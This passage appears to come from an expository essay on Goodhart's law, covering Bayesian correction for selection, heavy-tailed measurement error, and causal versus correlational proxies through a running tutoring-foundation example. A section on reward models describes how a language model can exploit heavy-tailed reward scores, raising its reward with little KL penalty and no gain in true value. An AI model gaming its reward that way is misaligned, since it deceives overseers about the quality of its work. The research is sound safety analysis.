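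Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, think the classification is somewhat arbitrary and favour correcting for selection in both cases. Their adjustment divides the probability of the data under each possible true value by the chance that such a value would have been selected. In a simulation where selection dropped whole pairs, so that no correction was necessary, the ordinary 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 90 per cent of the time and had an average length of 0.52. The adjusted intervals contained it 89 per cent of the time and had an average length of 0.55. But the ordinary intervals reached 90 per cent only on average over the prior. They did much worse for small true values, which seldom passed the selection, while the adjusted intervals stayed close to 90 per cent. If small values are more common than the prior implies, coverage therefore falls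 for the ordinary intervals but barely changes for the adjusted ones. The adjustment thus protects against a wrong prior while making the intervals only slightly longer.

The correction can fail when the prior is wrong, as a simulation by Yekutieli shows. It had 100,000 true effects, most of them tiny, and a standard test selected the 932 whose estimates stood out. With the correct prior, 95 per cent intervals contained 95.3 per cent of the selected effects. Yekutieli then used a flat prior, a common default that treats all values as equally likely. The intervals still contained 95.1 per cent of all 100,000 effects, but only 65.4 per cent of the selected ones. A check on all the effects would therefore have missed the failure.

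Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also argues for conditioning on the selection. He shows that one can treat the resulting adjustment as a change of prior, because dividing by the chance of selection has the same effect as starting with more weight on values that would seldom be selected. So the disagreement about selection is largely about priors.

Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, reach a similar conclusion about clinical trials that may stop early. They describe two investigators who collect identical data. One always planned to take ten measurements, and the other would have stopped after five if the average had exceeded a threshold. If the threshold and the true effect are independent in the prior, as in the usual Bayesian analysis, the stopping plan is irrelevant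 and both investigators estimate the effect at 0.89. If investigators tend to set higher thresholds for treatments that work better, continuing past five measurements is evidence of a larger effect, and the second investigator's estimate rises to 1.62. The true effect in the simulation was 2. One simulated trial proves little, and the prior assumed a threshold that is almost always about half a unit below the true effect, but the reasoning doesn't depend on those numbers. Each investigator is calibrated for the set of trials that their own prior describes, so Kristensen and Parner call calibration in this sense "a fairly weak property".

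The right correction also depends on who is asking. In *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, Hoff and Tokdar (2025) imagine a study that singles out one school in a county as underperforming. The county superintendent wants the method to be right on average, whichever school it names. The named school's staff want it to be right in the cases where it names their school. With an accurate prior, the ordinary posterior meets the superintendent's requirement exactly, but it doesn't give each school the same assurance. Hoff and Tokdar prove that intervals with a guaranteed hit rate for each school, whatever the true values, must have infinite average width in the standard normal model. Like the superintendent, the foundation wants good results on average, across all its grants. It needs no separate penalty for having picked the winner if its prior is accurate and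 includes whatever the applicants share, but it must take more care over that prior than it would for a programme picked at random.

### Demski's withdrawal

In their 2018 essay on delegation, Demski and Garrabrant described regressional failure as predictable disappointment and claimed that a Bayesian estimate removes it. A year later, Demski withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, arguing that it depended on an ambiguity in the word "predictable" and that Bayesian estimation doesn't fully remove even regressional failure.

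If "predictable" means predictable by the agent's own prior, the theorem settles the matter. Demski wanted a stronger condition, that nobody can improve the agent's estimates with a systematic correction based only on those estimates. The foundation that halves its scores fails this test. Whenever it forecasts 2, the score was 4 and the programme is worth 0.8 on average. Someone who knows nothing about pilots but has a record of past forecasts and outcomes could correct the forecasts by multiplying them by 0.4.

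Demski gives the example of an agent whose estimates above 0.99 are nearly always too high, with a true average of 0.5. A learner that tracks its own calibration would lower those estimates, leaving its top choices with estimates of around 0.989. A commenter asked why an overestimate matters if the option with the highest score is still the best one. In this example it isn't, because the correction moves the former favourites below many other options. Demski conceded that a correction applied just before the choice changes nothing if it keeps the options in order, as multiplying every estimate by 0.4 does. Even then, the size of the estimates can affect earlier decisions, such as whether to spend resources keeping a category of options open.

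A Bayesian agent may fail to make such a correction even if it has the bookkeeper's records. Its hypotheses are about programmes, pupils and pilots, and Demski points out that a rule about the agent's own averages, like the bookkeeper's, is hard to express as an ordinary hypothesis.

The rule would be unnecessary if one of the agent's hypotheses were true, a condition called realizability. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, the agent's probability for any series of observations is at least w times the probability under the true hypothesis. The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), no matter how long the series is. For w = 0.01 the limit is 4.6, which leaves little room for a bias that goes on forever.

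If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, the limit applies only to the gap between the agent and its best hypothesis, which may itself be badly biased. Suppose the foundation considers only noise variances of 0.5 and 1, but the true variance is 4. The widely scattered scores fit a variance of 1 better, and after twenty scores the odds in its favour will typically have risen from even to more than 200 to 1. The foundation becomes certain of the wrong variance and keeps dividing by 2. Demski notes that in other cases the probabilities may never settle, swinging back and forth as evidence comes in.

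Demski's post was partly a response to Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher who had argued that an agent with a full account of its uncertainty about value has no Goodhart problem left. Armstrong agreed in reply that realizability is necessary, and proposed to secure it by definition. If human preferences are whatever a specified procedure constructs from the evidence, then the right answer is among the possible outputs, provided the set of possibilities is enormous. Demski preferred methods that work without such a set, partly because people may not have a utility function at all. Another commenter suggested the weaker requirement that every plan ruled out by the true preferences is also ruled out by at least one hypothesis. Maximizing the average can still select such a plan if it scores highly enough under the other hypotheses.

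Experience with Bayesian neural networks suggests that convenient assumptions about the prior and the errors are often wrong. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied agents that learn simple video games by estimating how much future reward each action will bring. They artificially sharpened the posterior, making the agents more certain than Bayes' rule allowed. This should have lowered the scores if the prior and the model of the errors were correct, but it raised them, even on the game for which they had tuned the unsharpened agent. They found that trained networks had far more large weights than the usual normal prior implies, and that the errors matched neither of the two distributions that researchers usually assume. A better-fitting prior improved the results. More data eventually outweighs a bad prior, but a bad model of the errors leaves the agent's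 uncertainty estimates wrong however long it learns.

Demski thought calibrated learning was the better answer to regressional failure, because it can be guaranteed to remove systematic bias without assuming that any hypothesis is true. But the guarantee holds only eventually, after enough cases of each kind. The agent will always prefer high estimates, and those above 0.99 may be so rare that it acts on several before any bias in them is clear. Calibration also requires outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The foundation has to wait years to see what pupils still know, and an agent that is unsure what people value may never observe the true value of anything.

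### The posterior as a proxy

The AI Safety Camp team pointed out that no real agent has the ideal posterior, which captures everything the designers know. Priors are hard to write down and exact updating takes too much computation, so the agent maximizes the average under an estimated posterior instead. This estimated average, M′, is a proxy for the ideal average, M, just as the raw score U was a proxy for V. Picking the option with the highest M′ favours options whose M′ is too high, which the team called a second-level Goodhart's law.

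The team doubted that accounting for uncertainty about the posterior, by averaging over several candidate posteriors, would help. That average is also an estimate, so the same problem recurs at a third level. And if the designers had knowledge that could improve the estimated posterior, they should have used it the first time. The team still hoped that the gap between M′ and M would be smaller than the gap between U and V.

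For the ten applicants, the table shows how much the winner's raw score and the foundation's forecast each overstate the winner's true value on average.

| Foundation's mistake | Raw score too high by | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Believes noise variance is 1; it is 4 | 2.75 | 1.03 |
| Same, and fits the prior to the scores | 2.75 | 2.06 |
| Ignores the shared curriculum (γ² = 1/2) | 2.90 | 0.29 |
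| Believes noise variance is 4; it is 1 | 1.09 | −0.65 |

If the prior is right and the foundation assumes a noise variance between zero and the true value, its forecast overestimates less than the raw score does. If it assumes too high a variance, the forecast is too low, and for very precise pilots it can be further from the truth than the raw score. When the true noise variance is 0.25, this happens if the foundation assumes a variance above 0.67.

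These cases make the estimated posterior look better than it is, because the foundation makes the same mistake about every applicant and so still picks the right one. Suppose instead that the foundation believes all ten pilots have a noise variance of 1, but the tenth has a variance of 24 because its provider tested only a few pupils and didn't say so. The tenth programme comes top about a third of the time. When it does, the foundation expects about 2.7 on average and gets about 0.2. Over all cases, the foundation's choice is worth 0.79 on average, compared with about 1.05 if it had known about the noise. It would have made the same choices from the raw scores, since it shrinks all ten by half. To choose better, it would need to know which estimate is unreliable.

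## Does averaging protect against failures at extreme scores?

Very high scores, like that of the noisy pilot in the last example, can mislead in two ways, and averaging over value hypotheses handles them differently. The error may have a long tail, in which case an enormous score is mostly a sign of an enormous error, or true value may fall once the score passes some point. Ordinary data can often reveal a long-tailed error, but they may contain no evidence of such a fall.

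### When a high score is probably a mistake

Suppose true values again follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and 99% of pilots have noise variance 1. The other 1% have a fault, such as a marker using the wrong answer key, and their noise variance is 100. The foundation knows how common faults are but not which pilots have them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault at each score. The foundation would divide the score by 2 if it knew the pilot was sound and by 101 if it knew it was faulty, so the posterior mean is the average of those two results, weighted by the probability of each case given the score.

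| Score | Chance that the pilot was faulty | Posterior mean | Forecast if the foundation assumes no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 | 2 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 | 3 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 5 |

The posterior mean reaches its peak of about 1.9 at a score of about 4.3, then falls sharply, so a programme that scores 10 has a much lower expected value than one that scores 2.

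With a thousand applicants, about ten pilots are faulty and the top score is typically around 15. A foundation that assumes no faults funds the top-scoring programme, expects about 7.5 and gets about 0.15. One that knows about the faults looks for a score near 4.3, and will almost always find an applicant with a posterior mean of at least 1.7. Both foundations follow the same rule and differ only in whether their hypotheses allow for faults.

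The foundation could learn about these faults from the scores of past pilots, without observing any true values. About one pilot in 180 scores above 6 or below −6, compared with one in 45,000 if all the noise had variance 1.

The AI Safety Camp team plotted curves of the same kind, including one for the earlier example, in which each action's error has a randomly chosen size. For another, the team drew true values and errors from a family of distributions and varied the heaviness of the tails separately for each. The expected true value stopped growing with the score only when the errors had heavier tails than the true values and tails at least as heavy as those of the Laplace distribution, which fall off exponentially. A third case combined three heavy-tailed sources of error centred on different values. The curve then rose and fell several times, so misleading scores can lie in the middle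 of the range as well as at the top.

### How heavy the tail has to be

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about a chooser who accepts anything that scores at least t, as t grows without limit. In both, the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and has a finite mean, and X is an error independent of V.

The theorem for heavy tails has two further assumptions. The error must be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Formally,

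P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

Log-normal and power-law errors qualify. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by a clear margin, so that tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p above 1. Then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V].

As a chooser raises the minimum score it will accept, the options it picks can end up no better than a random draw. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

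The theorem for light tails requires that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows, meaning that an error above t becomes less and less likely to also exceed t + 1. Normal errors satisfy this. If V also has no upper bound, E[V | U > t] grows without limit.

The two results come from comparing explanations of a very high score. A normal error with standard deviation 1 is about 15,000 times likelier to exceed 9 than to exceed 10, so an extra unit of true value V makes a score above 10 far more likely. If the tail of the error X instead shrinks like 1/x², exceeding 9 is only 1.23 times as likely as exceeding 10, and exceeding 99 is only 1.02 times as likely as exceeding 100. Extra true value then barely changes the chance of a very high score, so moderate values of V keep their original proportions. The proof also has to show that two other explanations are unlikely. V and X are unlikely to both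 be fairly large, because one huge error is likelier than two middling contributions, and V is unlikely to supply nearly the whole score, because it has the lighter tail.

Exponential tails don't meet the conditions of either theorem. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers them when true values have an upper bound. For example, a programme might have value 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If half of all programmes work, the probability that one works given its score depends on the error distribution as follows (each distribution has scale 1).

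| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Laplace error, the probability never exceeds 73 per cent at any score. With heavy-tailed t-distributed error, it peaks at 76 per cent at a score of about 2.3, then falls back towards a half as the score rises. Gui and colleagues calculate that, with t-distributed error, choosing the highest-scoring candidate works best when there are 11 candidates and gives worse results when there are more.

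The answer also depends on the tail of V. If errors are normal but true values are heavy-tailed because a few programmes are astonishingly good, an enormous score is good evidence of an enormous value. Bayesian statisticians have studied such conflicts between a prior and an outlying observation since the 1970s, and *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) traces the work back to papers by Dawid and O'Hagan. Roughly, the posterior stays near the observation if the errors have the lighter tail, and near the prior if the true values do. The foundation therefore has to judge whether very high scores come more often from brilliant programmes or from botched pilots.

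*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises against optimizing a flawed measurement too hard if its error is heavy-tailed, but says one can go "full speed ahead" if the error is light-tailed. This advice applies to maximizing the raw score. An agent that maximizes the posterior mean under the correct error distribution can optimize as hard as it likes in either case, because the posterior mean already falls where the scores stop being informative. Averaging therefore solves this problem for an agent that includes the correct error tail among its hypotheses and gives it enough weight.

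The tail of the error distribution is hard to estimate because extreme errors are rare. Gui and colleagues prove that if even a tiny fraction of errors come from a power-law distribution and the rest are normal, the expected true value eventually returns to the average as scores rise. The size of the fraction affects only how high scores must be before this happens. They also prove that a fraction f of such errors can change the expected result of picking the best of N by at most N × f times the gap between the best and worst possible values. If one score in a million has such an error, the expected result of picking the best of 100 changes by at most a ten-thousandth of that gap. No finite set of trials can therefore rule out a downturn with more candidates.

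Errors that are light-tailed in the theorem's sense aren't reassuring either. Both kinds of pilot in the answer-key example have normal errors, so the light-tail theorem applies, and the posterior mean eventually climbs again. But it doesn't get back to 1.9 until a score of about 192, which is 19 standard deviations out even for a faulty pilot. At any score the foundation will see, the faults have the same effect as a heavy tail.

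### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues focused on reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score an AI system's answers. Developers train language models to get high scores from them, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. They usually measure this movement with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer.

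The KL penalty doesn't help if the scores are heavy-tailed. A model can give answers that score above some huge t with probability c/t and otherwise behave as before. This adds about c to its average score, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average score can be made arbitrarily high this way, with almost no penalty and no gain in true value. Picking the best of n answers is less vulnerable because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a class of heavy-tailed scores with tails thinner than a power law, the score of the best of n grows only as a power of log n.

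To find out which case applied in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with two small reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. Starling also scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and those scores looked approximately normal. Its scores for the random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores. They concluded that the tails were probably light.

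These tests measured the tail of the score U, but the theorems are about the tail of the error X. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but are little evidence of whether the errors are independent of true value. Other researchers had seen true performance fall under heavy optimization against small reward models. Light-tailed, independent error can't explain that fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that the error depended on true value.

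Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the light-tail theorem fails because the error depends on the true value. The true value V is standard normal. The error averages zero at every true value, but its variance is 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and 0 otherwise. Nearly all very high scores then come from options with V between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0 as the score increases. The limit should be 1, because among those options the ones with V near 1 need the least error to reach a high score. The expected true value is still bounded, whereas under independence it would grow without limit.

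When error depends on true value, a very high score can also be evidence that the true value is low. Suppose that half of all programmes work and have pilots with error standard deviation 1, while the other half don't work and have badly run pilots with error standard deviation 2. At a score of 2, the odds are two to one that the programme works. At a score of 6, they are about 1,500 to one that it doesn't. Gui and colleagues prove that, for normal errors whose variance depends on true value, extreme scores most likely come from whichever true value has the noisiest measurements. In their simulations with the noisiest errors at the lowest values, taking the top score among 512 candidates did detectably worse than choosing among fewer in four of six settings. In one of those four, the score still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

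*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case with heavy-tailed error where the errors are largest when the goal is smallest, so maximizing the proxy minimizes the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law strong when over-optimizing does harm, as it does here. They call it weak when over-optimizing achieves nothing, which is what happens if the goal returns to its average.

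More recent measurements compare scores directly with true outcomes. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct more often than the average answer. All six exceptions were in coding.

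In coding, the answer that one 7-billion-parameter Starling model scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than an answer picked at random. Kwa and colleagues had found approximately normal scores from a Starling model of the same size, so such a distribution is weak evidence that high scores are trustworthy. Gui and colleagues also tested how well different statistics predicted where limiting the number of candidates would help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the top scores got 0.355. Comparing the correctness of top-scoring answers with the average got 0.983, and measuring how often the model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one got 0.972.

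"Heavy tail" doesn't always mean the same thing in this literature. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail separately for each prompt, with scores scaled between 0 and 1, and call it heavy when many answers score close to the maximum.

### When more stops being better

So far the failures have come from scores that measure poorly. Now suppose the foundation measures everything perfectly and is deciding how many hours of tutoring to give each pupil, but no programme has gone beyond 10. Each hour up to 10 has added 1 unit of lasting learning. Under the hypothesis Steady, each further hour also adds 1 unit, while under Burnout it removes 3.

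The two hypotheses give every observation at 10 hours or fewer the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same number, so their odds stay at the prior odds however many pupils we observe in that range.

If Burnout has probability p, each hour beyond 10 changes the average by (1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p, so the average keeps rising with the hours as long as p is below 1/4. If the foundation can give at most 100 hours, it chooses as follows.

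| Probability of Burnout | Hours chosen | Average value | Value if Burnout is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 64 | −260 |
| 0.24 | 100 | 13.6 | −260 |
| 0.26 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Raising the probability of disaster from 0.24 to 0.26 cuts the plan from 100 hours to 10, even though no observations inform that probability. Below the threshold, the small chance of disaster doesn't reduce the planned hours at all.

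The result about overestimation still holds here. If Burnout is true in a tenth of all such cases, then out of ten foundations that choose 100 hours, nine get 100 and one gets −260, so the average is 64, as forecast. But the foundation needs a reason for the 0.1. If it chose that number only because it had no better one, the forecast of 64 is no better justified.

One trial beyond the familiar range would show which hypothesis is true. At 12 hours, Steady implies a value of 12 and Burnout a value of 4. A foundation that learned the truth before committing would average 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 instead of 64. But as with calibration, the outcome may come years late or never.

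The protection from averaging depends on how bad the extremes are under the hypotheses. Demski warned of total loss in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. This can occur under any hypothesis with less than half of the total weight, even the true one. Armstrong replied that this holds only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. He argued that if true utility drops steeply whenever some key ingredient is missing, maximizing the average will avoid the drop and limit the losses.

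The tutoring example partly supports Armstrong. Suppose the harm under Burnout grows with the square of the hours beyond 10, so the value of h hours is 10 − (h − 10)². If Burnout has probability 0.1, average utility now peaks at 14.5 hours, where the value under Burnout is about −10. If it has probability 0.01, the peak is at 59.5 hours, where the value under Burnout is about −2,440. Steep losses lead to a compromise instead of a sudden jump, but the compromise is still dangerous if the hypothesis that predicts the harm has too little weight.

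Garrabrant's circle example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* shows that this can happen even when nobody misjudges a curve. Suppose score and true value are jointly normal, each with standard deviation 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, except that no points exist outside a circle of radius 5. A chooser who doesn't know about the circle forecasts a true value of 0.8 times the score, which is 2.4 at a score of 3 and 3.9 at 4.9. A chooser who does know also forecasts 2.4 at 3, but their forecast peaks at about 2.7 near 3.7, then falls to 2.0 at 4.5, 0.9 at 4.9 and zero at 5.

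Maximizing the posterior mean works well here if the chooser knows about the circle, since the chooser then looks for scores near 3.7 and ignores higher ones. But even without the boundary, only about one point in 5,000 would lie outside the circle, so a sample of a thousand ordinary programmes would probably contain none either way. The chooser could hardly use such a sample to decide which forecast to trust.

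### Are the best-looking plans familiar ones?

Averaging would be safer than these examples suggest if the plans with the highest averages were mostly familiar ones, on which the hypotheses agree. A commenter on Demski's post argued that they would be, because many readings of the data support a familiar plan, while some count against an unfamiliar one. If even one plausible hypothesis assigns a plan very low utility, the agent has good reason to ask its overseer before going ahead.

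Demski saw no reason why the best plans should be familiar. There are far more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, and the hypotheses' ratings of them vary more, so a thorough search is likely to find an unfamiliar plan with a higher average than any familiar one. Asking for clarification has diminishing returns, and the agent will eventually be left with hypotheses that its evidence can't separate. The commenter wondered how a capable agent could have ruled out every hypothesis that rated the unfamiliar plan badly. Demski replied that it needn't have ruled them out, because high ratings from the other hypotheses could outweigh the bad ones in the average.

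The commenter's last suggestion was that a well-designed agent would recognize how little it knows about unfamiliar plans. It would start by rating each one at the average for such plans and need a good deal of evidence to change that rating. This is shrinkage again, and it works if the agent's estimate of that average is right.

Demski said that estimating how often the best-looking plan will be terrible under the true hypothesis requires an assumption about highly optimized plans, and didn't know of anyone who had investigated the question. In a simple model, the answer depends on the tails of the distribution of ratings. Suppose four hypotheses have equal weight, and each rates unfamiliar plans independently, with an average rating of zero.

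If the ratings are standard normal, the best of a million plans has an average rating of about 2.4. A plan with an average that high nearly always has good ratings under all four hypotheses, and the chance that any of them is below zero is about 1 per cent, so the commenter is right in this case. If the ratings are heavy-tailed and symmetric, the plan with the highest average typically has an enormous rating under one hypothesis. Its other three ratings are like those of an arbitrary plan, so the chance that at least one is below zero is about 7 in 8. Demski is right in this case, because the extreme rating under one hypothesis determines which plan is chosen.

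Assuming independence probably makes the normal case look too good, because hypotheses learned from the same data can be wrong in the same way. All four might then give a bad plan a high score.

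## Does averaging protect against mistaking correlation for cause?

Hypotheses learned from the same data can share a mistake, and a common one is to record what correlates with value but not what causes it. The distinction is between E[V | U = u], the average true value of the cases that turn out to have the score u, and E[V | do(U = u)], the average true value that would follow if somebody set the score to u. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the chooser overrides whatever normally determines the score, while everything the score influences still responds to it as before.

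Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, gives the example of a government that offers job training. People who took the course are more often employed. The course may have taught them something useful, in which case enrolling more people will raise employment. Or employers may send their most promising workers on courses, in which case enrolling other people will have no effect. The employment rate among people who trained is the same under both explanations, but the rate if everyone trained would differ.

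The first quantity is the right one for choosing among options that already exist. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of picking an algorithm by its results on some test inputs, which doesn't affect how well the algorithm works. The tutoring foundation is in the same position when it picks one of a hundred programmes by pilot gain. The second quantity is the right one when the chooser changes an option, as the foundation does when it pays for coaching to raise a programme's scores. Some decisions need both quantities. If the winning pilot had thirty pupils taught by its founder, and the grant expands it to three thousand, the foundation should estimate what such a programme will be worth after the expansion.

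Averaging over hypotheses doesn't determine which quantity to average. For coaching, it should be the learning that coaching produces under each hypothesis. If it is instead the average value of cases with a similar score, the proof that the posterior mean avoids the optimizer's curse doesn't apply.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant classify causal failures by where the chooser acts. The chooser may act on a shared cause of the score and the true value. In their example, pupils take two tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, this changes one of the reasons for the correlation, so each score probably predicts the other less well. The pupils may still be better off, but the score is less useful for the next decision, and a drastic intervention can do less good than a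 mild one.

The chooser can also act on a variable through which the true value affects the score. For example, pupils who have learned more finish more questions in the time allowed, which raises their scores. If the foundation gives everybody an extra half-hour, scores rise but learning does not change. In the pure case, where the chooser sets this variable to the same level for everybody, the score no longer carries any information about the true value.

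Lastly, the chooser can set the score directly, as a teacher does who alters the marks. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

A wrong idea of the causes can also mislead a chooser who only selects, although the failure is then regressional or extremal. Suppose that parental help raises both pilot gains and lasting learning, and that nothing else connects the two. High gains then predict more learning across all families, but not among families that give the same amount of help. If a foundation recruits from a neighbourhood where all families give the same amount of help, picking the top scores won't select for lasting learning.

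Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a learner that ignores the causal structure behind its data can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. They distinguish three structures: a hidden shared cause, a variant they call mirror confounding, and a cascade. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz goes further and traces all Goodhart failures to mistaken beliefs about a causal diagram, including errors about the shape of a relationship or the distribution of its noise. The belief may have been wrong from the start, or it may have become wrong because the world changed or because the agent's own action had effects through a route the diagram left out, as when the thirty-pupil pilot grew to three thousand.

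### Raising a score by two standard deviations

Suppose the foundation has records of many past pupils' test scores and lasting learning. The two are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The foundation can pay for something that raises an average pupil's score from 0 to 2. Past pupils who scored 2 had lasting learning of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, so a hypothesis based only on this association predicts a gain of 1.6.

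Now consider two causal hypotheses. In the first, scores cause learning, perhaps because a pupil who does well moves to a faster class:

V = 0.8 × U + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.

In the second, learning causes scores:

U = 0.8 × V + noise, where the noise again has variance 0.36.

Under the first, raising the score by 2 raises learning by 1.6. Under the second it does nothing for learning.

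Both hypotheses imply the same joint distribution for the records. In each, the variable on the left has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and the correlation is 0.8, and a joint normal distribution is fully determined by its means, variances and correlation. Any set of records is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, so the prior odds don't change, as with Steady and Burnout.

Hidden shared causes widen the range of possible effects. Suppose help at home, C, also has mean 0 and variance 1, that U = 0.9 × C + noise, and that V = 1.38 × C − 0.44 × U, perhaps because pupils with high scores become complacent. The variances of U and V are still 1 and their correlation is still 0.8, but raising the score by 2 now lowers learning by 0.88. If there is no limit on how strong the shared cause can be, the records fit an effect of any size in either direction.

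Staying with the first two hypotheses, suppose the foundation could instead spend the money on something with a sure gain of 1.0. The table shows the gain the foundation should expect at different probabilities that scores cause learning. The last column assumes the foundation can find out which hypothesis is true before committing the money.

| Chance that scores cause learning | Average gain from raising scores | Choice | Expected gain if an experiment comes first |
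|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | sure gain | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | sure gain | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | sure gain | 1.36 |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | raise scores | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | raise scores | 1.54 |

At even odds, the experiment is worth 0.3, minus its cost and the loss from delay. Half the time it reveals a gain of 1.6, and otherwise the foundation falls back on the option that yields 1.0.

Averaging over these causal hypotheses removes the overestimate if their weights are sound. If scores cause learning in half of all such situations, foundations that forecast 0.8 and raise scores will get 0.8 on average. A foundation that went by the association would forecast 1.6 and also get 0.8 on average. Averaging over many hypotheses that all go by the association wouldn't help, since if each predicts 1.6, so does their average. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through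 Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the Bayesian method of calculating the intervention's effect under each causal model and then averaging the effects.

Kaptein compares averaging with the usual practice of picking the most probable causal structure and treating it as known. If the probability that scores cause learning is 0.6, the usual practice leads the foundation to expect a gain of 1.6 and raise scores. But the average gain is 0.96, which is less than the sure gain. Kaptein proves that averaging is optimal if the prior matches the process that generates the cases, and warns that picking one structure may do better if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

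The warning's example has two structures that imply effects of opposite sign. Any effect smaller than some threshold is a heavy loss, and averaging leads to an action near zero that fails under both structures. That would result from averaging the two recommended actions, but choosing the action with the lowest average loss would lead to a large action, which incurs no loss under either structure.

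Averaging still depends on the prior. If scores cause learning in only one such situation out of ten, a foundation that starts at even odds forecasts 0.8 and gets 0.16 on average. No number of additional records of the same kind will correct the forecast.

### Records and experiments

The foundation will not normally know the slope or the noise, so it needs a prior over those numbers under each hypothesis. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two linear, normally distributed variables, the odds between the two causal directions then settle at a constant that depends only on the priors as the records accumulate. In standardized units, a foundation that finds the fitted slope and noise twice as plausible under one direction will end up with odds of two to one for that direction, however many records it collects.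 In one of the paper's simulations, the odds settled in favour of the wrong direction.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) recommends choosing priors so that two causal graphs get the same marginal likelihood if they describe the same family of distributions. Data then don't change the odds between those graphs, so the foundation at least won't mistake a feature of its prior for evidence.

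Records can sometimes reveal the direction of causation if the distributions aren't normal. Suppose scores are +1 or −1 equally often, and learning is the score plus an unrelated +1 or −1, so it is −2, 0 or 2. Predicting learning from the score leaves an error of +1 or −1 whatever the score is. Predicting the score from learning with the best straight line leaves no error when learning is 2 or −2, and an error of +1 or −1 when learning is 0. If learning caused the score, with independent noise, the size of the error wouldn't depend on learning in this way. With normal distributions, the error looks independent of the predictor in both directions.

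Methods of this kind make their own assumptions, such as that there is no hidden shared cause. Kaptein knows of no general way to calculate the probability of each structure from data, and of no method that works well when the supposed cause has only two values, such as being in a programme or not. The foundation most often deals with causes of this kind.

An experiment works much faster. Suppose the foundation picks pupils at random and raises their scores to 2. If scores cause learning, these pupils' learning will average 1.6 with variance 0.36, and if learning causes scores, it will average 0 with variance 1. When the first hypothesis is true, four pupils are typically enough to shift the odds in its favor by a factor of more than 300. Lungu and colleagues prove that the probability of the wrong causal direction falls exponentially once experimental data grow along with the records. They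 also show that only records can distinguish the hypothesis that learning causes scores from the hypothesis that the two are unrelated, because raising scores has no effect on learning under either one. The foundation's decision doesn't depend on which of these two is true.

An action counts as an experiment only if it doesn't depend on the usual causes of the thing being changed. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) calls this condition intervention independence. If teachers nominate pupils for coaching, they may nominate those who were about to improve, and the foundation will have collected more records instead of running an experiment. The condition also fails when a language model tests an idea by rephrasing a prompt to itself, because the same process produces both the change and the response.

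Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example in which an off-policy learner, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy, was misled by a correlation that didn't reflect a cause, while an on-policy learner, which learns from the results of its own current behaviour, was not.

### Does it help to mix several metrics?

Demski left causal failure out of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, calling it a "decision-theoretic can of worms". Manheim defended mixtures in the comments. He argued that causal failure happens when someone picks a metric that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, and that the damage is much smaller if a good part of the mixture is causally tied to the goal in a way that can't be gamed.

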